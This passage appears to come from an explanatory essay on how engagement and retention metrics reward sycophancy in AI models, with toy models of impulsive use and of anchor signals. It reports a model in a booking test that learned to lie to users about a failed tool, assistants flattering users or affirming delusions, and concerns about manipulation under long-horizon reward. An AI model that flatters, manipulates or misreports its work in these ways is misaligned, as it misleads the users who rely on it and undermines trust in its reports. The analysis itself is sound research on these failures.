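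In the café example, the flattering answer wins because quality has too little influence on whether users return. If users gave quality a weight of 1.3 instead of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the candid answer would win, because its 0.26 lead from quality would exceed the flattering answer's 0.24 lead from agreement. (An answer's total can exceed 1, so it is a score rather than a probability.) Users may give quality this much weight when they soon find out whether the answer worked, as when a program crashes or bad travel directions get them lost.

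Signals tied to the task, such as whether a user keeps an edit, should therefore reward sycophancy less than expressions of feeling do. This advantage disappears when users react before they can see the result. In Williams and colleagues' booking test, users had a clear task but couldn't see that the tool had failed, and the model learned to lie about it. Results are even slower or more ambiguous for business plans, medical worries and arguments with a partner, where people have the most reason to want agreement.

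### Inconsistent preferences

People's stated wishes don't always match their choices. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% of whom wished AI were better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. Yet most people in the experiment with three styles chose the sycophantic assistant. The survey and the experiment involved different people, but one person could plausibly want criticism in general and still not want it in a particular conversation.

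Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this kind of conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which is about online platforms such as social media. A person has a reflective side, which weighs the long-term value of using the platform, and an impulsive side, which sometimes continues regardless. The reflective side decides whether to open the app. Once the useful content has run out, it wants to leave, but the impulsive side continues with probability p after each item. The expected number of extra items is then

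p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

Suppose someone opens an assistant for a task that takes four messages, each worth 1 point to them. Every further message is worth −1 point, because they would rather be asleep.

| p | Extra messages | Total messages | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 5 | +3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7 | +1 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 13 | −5 |

If the developer makes the assistant harder to leave, for example by ending each answer with a compliment and a question, engagement rises from 5 messages to 13 while the value falls from +3 to −5. A developer who assumed that people do only what benefits them would wrongly conclude from the engagement figures in the table that the change had helped users.

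In the last row, a user who foresees the outcome will stop opening the app. Return visits are therefore more informative than message counts in this model, because the user's reflective side decides whether to return. This offers some support for tracking returns instead of time spent, though in practice people also open apps out of habit or loneliness.

Temptation explains only part of the problem with sycophancy. In the model, the reflective side knows what the service is worth, but a flattered user may be wrong about it. The person with the café plan may think carefully and return convinced that the advice was excellent, so even a signal that perfectly captured their considered judgment would reward the flattering answer.

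### Anchoring behavior to value

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt propose a way to interpret engagement and apply it to Twitter. They treat value as something the platform can't observe directly, and ask the designer to choose an "anchor", a rare behavior whose meaning is nearly certain. On Twitter they used the option to see a kind of post less often, because a person who selects it almost certainly did not value the post. The designer can then infer what other behaviors, such as likes and replies, mean from how they relate to the anchor, without having to assume that each one is a sign of value.

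A simple version for an assistant could use a button marked "this turned out to be wrong". Suppose that only misled users press it, and that they do so with probability c whatever else they do. Then for any pattern of behavior,

Pr(misled | behavior) = Pr(press | behavior)/c.

If 10% of misled users press the button (c = 10%), then a 3% press rate among users who returned after a flattering answer implies that 30% of them were misled. A 1% press rate among those who returned after a candid answer implies that 10% were. The developer could then count a return after flattery as weaker evidence of value than a return after candor.

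The method assumes that misled users are equally likely to press the button in every group, and flattery makes that doubtful. If flattered users notice their mistake only half as often, c is 5% for them and the true share misled is 60%. The anchor would then understate the harm where agreement is most persuasive. A surrogate fails in a similar way when a new version affects people in ways the signals don't capture.

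A better anchor for sycophancy would work even when the user doesn't notice it. For factual questions, a developer could have experts check a random sample of answers. For tutoring, it could use the unaided tests described earlier. Personal advice is harder, but the developer could ask a random sample of users months later what they did and whether they regret it, as some of the people who sent Claude's messages did. These measures are slow and expensive, so they would cover few conversations. The developer would use them to decide how much weight to give the behavioral signals, and would have to repeat them after each major change to the assistant.

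### What companies say they optimize

After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release and block a release because of the model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimizes, OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal but says it still tracks whether people return.

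Cursor rewards its coding agent for programmers' reactions to its work, while Meta judged its social chatbots by how much people used them. Cursor's approach should produce less sycophancy, because programmers can usually test the code they get.

Rewarding long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem, because it would penalize flattery that users come to regret but not flattery they never recognize. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when a model learns to maximize reward over longer periods, because the model can then influence what the user will want later. They did not find significantly more harm in exploratory tests with up to 10 steps than in tests with one or two, but training was too unstable to settle the question.

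Developers can also reduce sycophancy without changing the reward. Lee describes simulated conversations in which eight models talked to users with delusional beliefs. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of answers affirming the delusions by 73.8%, and having the model check its answer first raised the reduction to 77%. If real users then returned less often, a company that judged the instruction by retention would have a reason to remove it.

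OpenAI's list of what it considers when choosing rewards includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, but it doesn't give the weights. Whether the assistant in the café example flatters depends on those weights, so outsiders can't predict the result from the list. They can test the finished assistant for sycophancy, but a general test may miss behavior that appears only with a few vulnerable users.
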